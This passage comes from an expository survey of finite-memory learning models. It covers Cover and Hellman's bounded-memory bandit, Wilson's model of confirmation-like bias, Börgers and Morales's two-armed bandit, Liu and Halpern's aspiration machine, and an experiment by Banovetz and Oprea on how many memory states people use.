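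These results all concern a learner who watches a stream of observations and gives an answer. They do not settle the bandit problem, where the learner also chooses which arm produces the next observation.

### Finite memory in a changing world

In the bandit, the hidden state is which coin is better, and it never changes. In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) study how much performance a learner loses when its memory is limited to B bits, the hidden state can change, and its actions can affect that state. They look for situations that require different actions but can't be distinguished from the current observation. If the memory has too few states to separate them, some loss is unavoidable, and its size depends on how often such situations arise and how much loss a wrong action causes.

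In the main example from Kutay and colleagues, an object moves at random around a ring of K positions, and the learner earns a reward for naming its position. Some readings give the position and others only the latest step, so the learner has to remember where the object was. The bound is exact if no readings are lost and the number of memory states divides K. With 16 positions and 8 memory states, the best learner is right half the time when it sees only the latest step. Their method for choosing what to remember was best or tied for best among methods with equal memory on nine of eleven standard test problems.

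The paper's question resembles Cover and Hellman's, but its result does not generalise their 1970 bound, which it does not cite. In the paper, the model is known, rewards are discounted, and the controller's rules may change with time. A bound that covers time-varying rules cannot have r* as a special case, because two bits of memory and a clock are enough to achieve r = 1 in the bandit.

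## What has the model shown about bounded rationality and exploration?

Economists have used finite-state learners to show that behaviour that looks like bad reasoning, such as ignoring good evidence, favouring one option for no reason or trying things at random, can be the best possible use of a small memory. Most of these economists came to the model through game theory, where theorists had used automata since the 1980s to describe players with simple strategies, and few cite Cover and Hellman.

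### Ignoring evidence

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studied an agent who must judge which of two initially equally likely claims, H or L, is true. In each period, the process stops with a small probability η, and the agent must then decide. Otherwise the agent receives another signal, which points to the truth with probability ρ. The agent has N memory states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

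When the stopping probability η is small, the best rule starts in the middle state, moves up one state after a signal for H and down one after a signal for L, and seldom leaves the two end states. As η shrinks, the probability of a correct decision approaches 1/(1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)ᴺ⁻¹). With ρ = 0.6 and N = 5 states, this is 83.5%, while an agent who never left the end states would be right only 69% of the time. Hellman and Cover's formula for a single coin with bias 0.6 or 0.4 gives the same limit, though Wilson's 2003 draft cites neither of them. Unlike their problem, Wilson's has an exact optimum, because the process eventually stops. As in Geiger and colleagues' bandit with limited play, the best probability of leaving an end state shrinks in proportion to √η.

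In the top state of five, Wilson's agent has odds of only about 5 to 1 on H, yet it ignores nearly every signal for L. A Bayesian with perfect memory and the same odds would keep revising them. If the agent reacted to every signal, it would often be in a middle state, where its information is worse, when it had to decide. Ignoring most signals for L does little harm because the agent expects a long wait, so even rare exits from the top state give it time to correct a mistake.

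Wilson also proved that the agent has no reason to break the rule in any memory state. The published version of *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014) treats the rule as the equilibrium of a game in which a new player takes over the memory each period.

Over a short period, this behaviour looks like confirmation bias. An agent with three states reaches an end state after one signal and may then ignore contrary signals for a long time. The same rule can strengthen two people's opposing beliefs when both read the same evenly balanced evidence. Suppose both have five states. One starts in state 2, leaning towards L, the other starts in state 4, leaning towards H, and both read four reports in the order L, H, H, L. The first person moves to state 1 and most likely stays there. The second moves to state 3, back to 4 and on to 5, and then most likely ignores the last report.

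Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave the same studies on capital punishment to 24 supporters and 24 opponents. Nearly all the supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and the opponents became more convinced that it does not. The model reproduces this outcome, but perhaps for a different reason. Wilson's agents agree on what each report shows and differ only in when they stop reacting, whereas the experimenters concluded that people interpret evidence to suit their beliefs.

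If signals vary in strength, Wilson's agent responds only to the strongest signal in each direction and ignores all weaker ones, as Cover and Hellman's machine does. To an observer, the agent seems to dismiss contrary evidence. The bandit player also chooses what to observe, so its bias looks to an observer like a failure to seek contrary evidence. For example, Cover and Hellman's machine for coins with biases 0.2 and 0.1 never ignores a head on the coin it disfavours, but it hardly ever tosses that coin.

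### Learning from an interested party

The best way to save memory is sometimes deterministic. *Learning with Limited Memory* (Chatterjee and Hu, 2021), which cites Hellman and Cover's work on randomisation, lets the agent choose when to stop collecting signals and penalises delay. If signals for hypotheses H and L are almost equally strong, exact Bayesian updating generally requires infinite memory. The best small machine then treats them as equally strong, so that one cancels the other. It does not randomise, and some extra memory states would not improve it. Crossing off one "pro" against one "con" can therefore be optimal even when their weights differ slightly.

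*Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025, revised October 2026) builds directly on Hellman and Cover's learning problem and on Wilson's work. In the model, the signals come from a sender who knows the truth and always wants the receiver to choose H, as a drug company wants approval from a regulator. The sender can't fake signals, but it sees the receiver's memory state and can force a decision at any time by stopping the signals. A Hellman–Cover machine always returns to the H end eventually, so the sender can always get H by waiting until it does and then stopping.

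The receiver's best defence is to make two memory states final, one for H and one for L, and to choose L if the sender stops before either is reached. The sender then gains nothing by stopping early. With this defence, a receiver with m states does only as well against the sender as one with m − 1 states does with an impartial source. With signals that are right 60% of the time and five states, the limit falls from 83.5% to 77.1%.

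The best policy here is to get stuck in a final state, which Cover and Hellman found so harmful in the bandit. The receiver randomizes when entering the final states rather than when leaving them. In state 4 of five, a signal for H moves the receiver to the final state with only a small probability, while a signal for L sends the receiver straight back to state 3. The receiver therefore takes a long time to decide and ignores all later signals. Two identical receivers who start in the same state and see the same signals can reach opposite final decisions.

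### Exploring with two or three states

Börgers and Morales (2004), in *Complexity Constraints in Two-Armed Bandit Problems*, returned to the choice between arms. They do not cite Cover or Hellman, and their bandit has no noise, so each arm gives the same payoff on every play. That payoff is drawn independently for each arm and is equally likely to be 0, x or 1, where x lies between 0 and 1. The agent discounts future payoffs by a factor of β per play.

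With unlimited memory, the agent should keep an arm that pays 1 and leave an arm that pays 0. If the first arm pays x, it is worth trying the other when β is at least 2 − 1/x, or about 0.46 for x = 0.65. For an agent this patient, three states are enough to play optimally:

- State 1: play A. Stay if it pays 1, and otherwise go to state 2.
- State 2: play B. Stay if it pays x or 1, and otherwise go to state 3.
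- State 3: play A for ever.

Two states are not enough, because the agent then has only one state for each arm. Suppose A pays x. If the agent never leaves A, it misses the cases where B pays 1. If it leaves and B pays 0, it returns to A with no record of having tried B, so it keeps trying B.

An agent that picks its first arm at random needs four memory states to play optimally. An arbitrary rule of always starting with A saves one of them, because an agent playing B then knows that it has already tried A.

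With only two states, the agent does best to experiment at random. When A pays x, it switches to B with some probability p. A high p finds a better arm sooner, but a low p wastes fewer plays if B pays 0. For x = 0.65, Börgers and Morales's formulas give these values, where the loss is the discounted average per play compared with unlimited memory:

| β | Best p | Loss per play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
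| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

In this model, p first rises with patience and then falls, whereas in standard bandit theory more patient agents are more willing to explore. A very patient agent can wait for a rare experiment, and rare experiments avoid most of the repeated visits to a bad arm. As β approaches 1, p shrinks in proportion to √(1 − β), the same kind of law as in Wilson's model. This decline is slow enough for the agent to find a better arm early in its expected playing time, so the loss tends to zero. In Cover and Hellman's bandit, some loss usually remains however long play lasts because the outcomes are noisy, whereas in this model one play reveals an arm's payoff exactly.

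Kocer (2011) also studied two independent arms and found that an agent's beliefs about them are correlated in a given memory state. The following calculation, which is not in Börgers and Morales's paper, shows how this can happen in the two-state machine. Suppose a very patient agent has played for a long time and is now playing A. If A pays x, then B almost certainly pays 0, since otherwise the agent would have moved to B and stayed there. If A pays 1, B is still equally likely to pay 0, x or 1. So the agent learns something about B from A's payoff, even though the arms are independent.

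### Keeping an arm that is good enough

In *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, Liu and Halpern (2020) designed a machine for many arms with unknown success rates. They cite Wilson but not Cover or Hellman. The machine starts with a very high aspiration level and compares each arm with an imaginary arm whose success rate equals that level. It tracks the comparison with a counter that starts at 0. After a success, the counter goes up by one with the probability that the imaginary arm would have failed. After a failure, it goes down by one with the probability that the imaginary arm would have succeeded. If the counter reaches 20, the machine keeps the arm for ever. If it reaches −3, the machine tries the next arm. Once it has rejected every arm, the machine lowers its aspiration level by one percentage point and starts again.

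For 50 arms this takes 115,000 states, or about 17 bits. In simulations of 50,000 plays, Liu and Halpern added a quick first pass to find roughly the right aspiration level. On average, the arm the machine chose then had a success rate 0.8 percentage points below that of the best arm. Among methods that need unlimited memory, the gap was 0.3 points for Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method, and 2.5 points for a rule that usually plays the arm with the best record and sometimes a random one.

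Liu and Halpern point out that their machine shows several human biases. It starts with a high aspiration level, rejects an arm much faster than it accepts one, and sticks with an arm that had an early lucky run. But they built these features in, whereas Wilson derived biases from an optimal rule. A second machine, which compares arms in pairs and has no aspiration level, did slightly better with slightly fewer states. The simulations therefore show that a biased rule can perform well, but they don't show that limited memory requires one.

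They also proved that no finite machine is fully optimal, in the sense that its average loss per play tends to zero whatever the success rates are. The proof assumes that all the success rates differ and that none is 1. If there are only two arms, neither rate may be 0. It considers two kinds of machine:

- Some machines can reach a state after which they play one arm for ever. A finite run of results leads there with positive probability. If that arm is the best one, rearrange the success rates among the arms so that it isn't. The same run of results is still possible, so the machine sometimes settles on a worse arm.
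- Other machines never settle. From every state, such a machine has some chance of soon playing an arm that is not the best. Since there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is above zero, and the average loss can't vanish.

In the second case, Liu and Halpern allow only two plays for the worse arm to appear. That may take as many plays as the machine has states, but the conclusion still holds. Their theorem is broader than Cover and Hellman's because it covers any number of arms with unknown rates, but it doesn't give the smallest possible loss for a given number of states.

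### Do people economise on states?

Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested the idea on people with a version of Börgers and Morales's bandit. They cite that paper and Wilson's, but not Cover or Hellman. The arm a person chose first always paid 65 points. The other arm paid 0, 65 or 100, with equal probability. Each play had a 10% chance of being the last. The best strategy was to try the second arm immediately.

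The main experiment had 180 participants in the United States, who took part online in three groups of 60 and played 20 games each. The first group had to keep track of their own choices and payoffs. The software changed the keys and their positions on the screen at every play, so that nobody could use a finger resting on a key as a reminder. For the second group, the screen showed what each arm had paid once they had tried it. In the last ten games, the two groups behaved very differently:

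| Behaviour | People kept track | Computer kept track |
|---|---|---|
| Chose more or less arbitrarily | 42% | 3% |
| Rarely tried the second arm | 18% | 12% |
| Played optimally | 35% | 72% |
| Other | 5% | 13% |

Banovetz and Oprea also estimated how many states each person's rule needed. Without help, 23 of the 60 people used one-state rules, 8 used two states, 14 used three and 7 used four. With the computer's help, 2 used one state, 10 used two, 8 used three and 34 used four. The rest fitted none of the rules.

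The best evidence that people try to use fewer states, rather than just responding to difficulty in general, comes from those who played optimally. Always starting with the same arm saves a state but earns no extra points. Among optimal players who had understood the instructions well, 75% always started with the same arm when they kept track themselves, compared with 21% when the computer kept track. General difficulty had a different effect: a third group, who kept track themselves while also memorising letters, took nearly twice as long over each choice but used much the same mix of rules as the group who only kept track. In a later test, 61 people played ten games with the computer's help and then ten without it. In the second ten, 38% of them moved to a rule with fewer states, compared with 7% of people who had help throughout.

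Other results are better explained by people avoiding mental effort in general than by their avoiding extra states. Choosing arbitrarily earns about 60 points per play, and always playing the same arm earns 65. Both take one state, so the number of states can't explain why so many people chose arbitrarily. Banovetz and Oprea suggest that typing any letter on the screen was slightly easier than working out which letter stood for which arm. Very few people used the best two-state rule, which would have had them try the second arm at random with probability 0.19 per play. When people had to keep track themselves, they used simpler rules, but often not the best of the simple rules.

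It is also unclear whether complicated rules are hard to use because of the memory they require. The computer's display saved people from having to remember past payoffs, but it also made it easier to see what to do next. In an earlier experiment by Oprea, people would pay to avoid rules with many states, and showing them the full history of the task did not reduce the amount they would pay. Banovetz and Oprea take this as a sign that most of the difficulty comes from handling many different contingencies rather than from remembering the past. If so, their experiment measures people's aversion to complicated rules, whereas Cover and Hellman's m is a fixed limit on what a learner can store.
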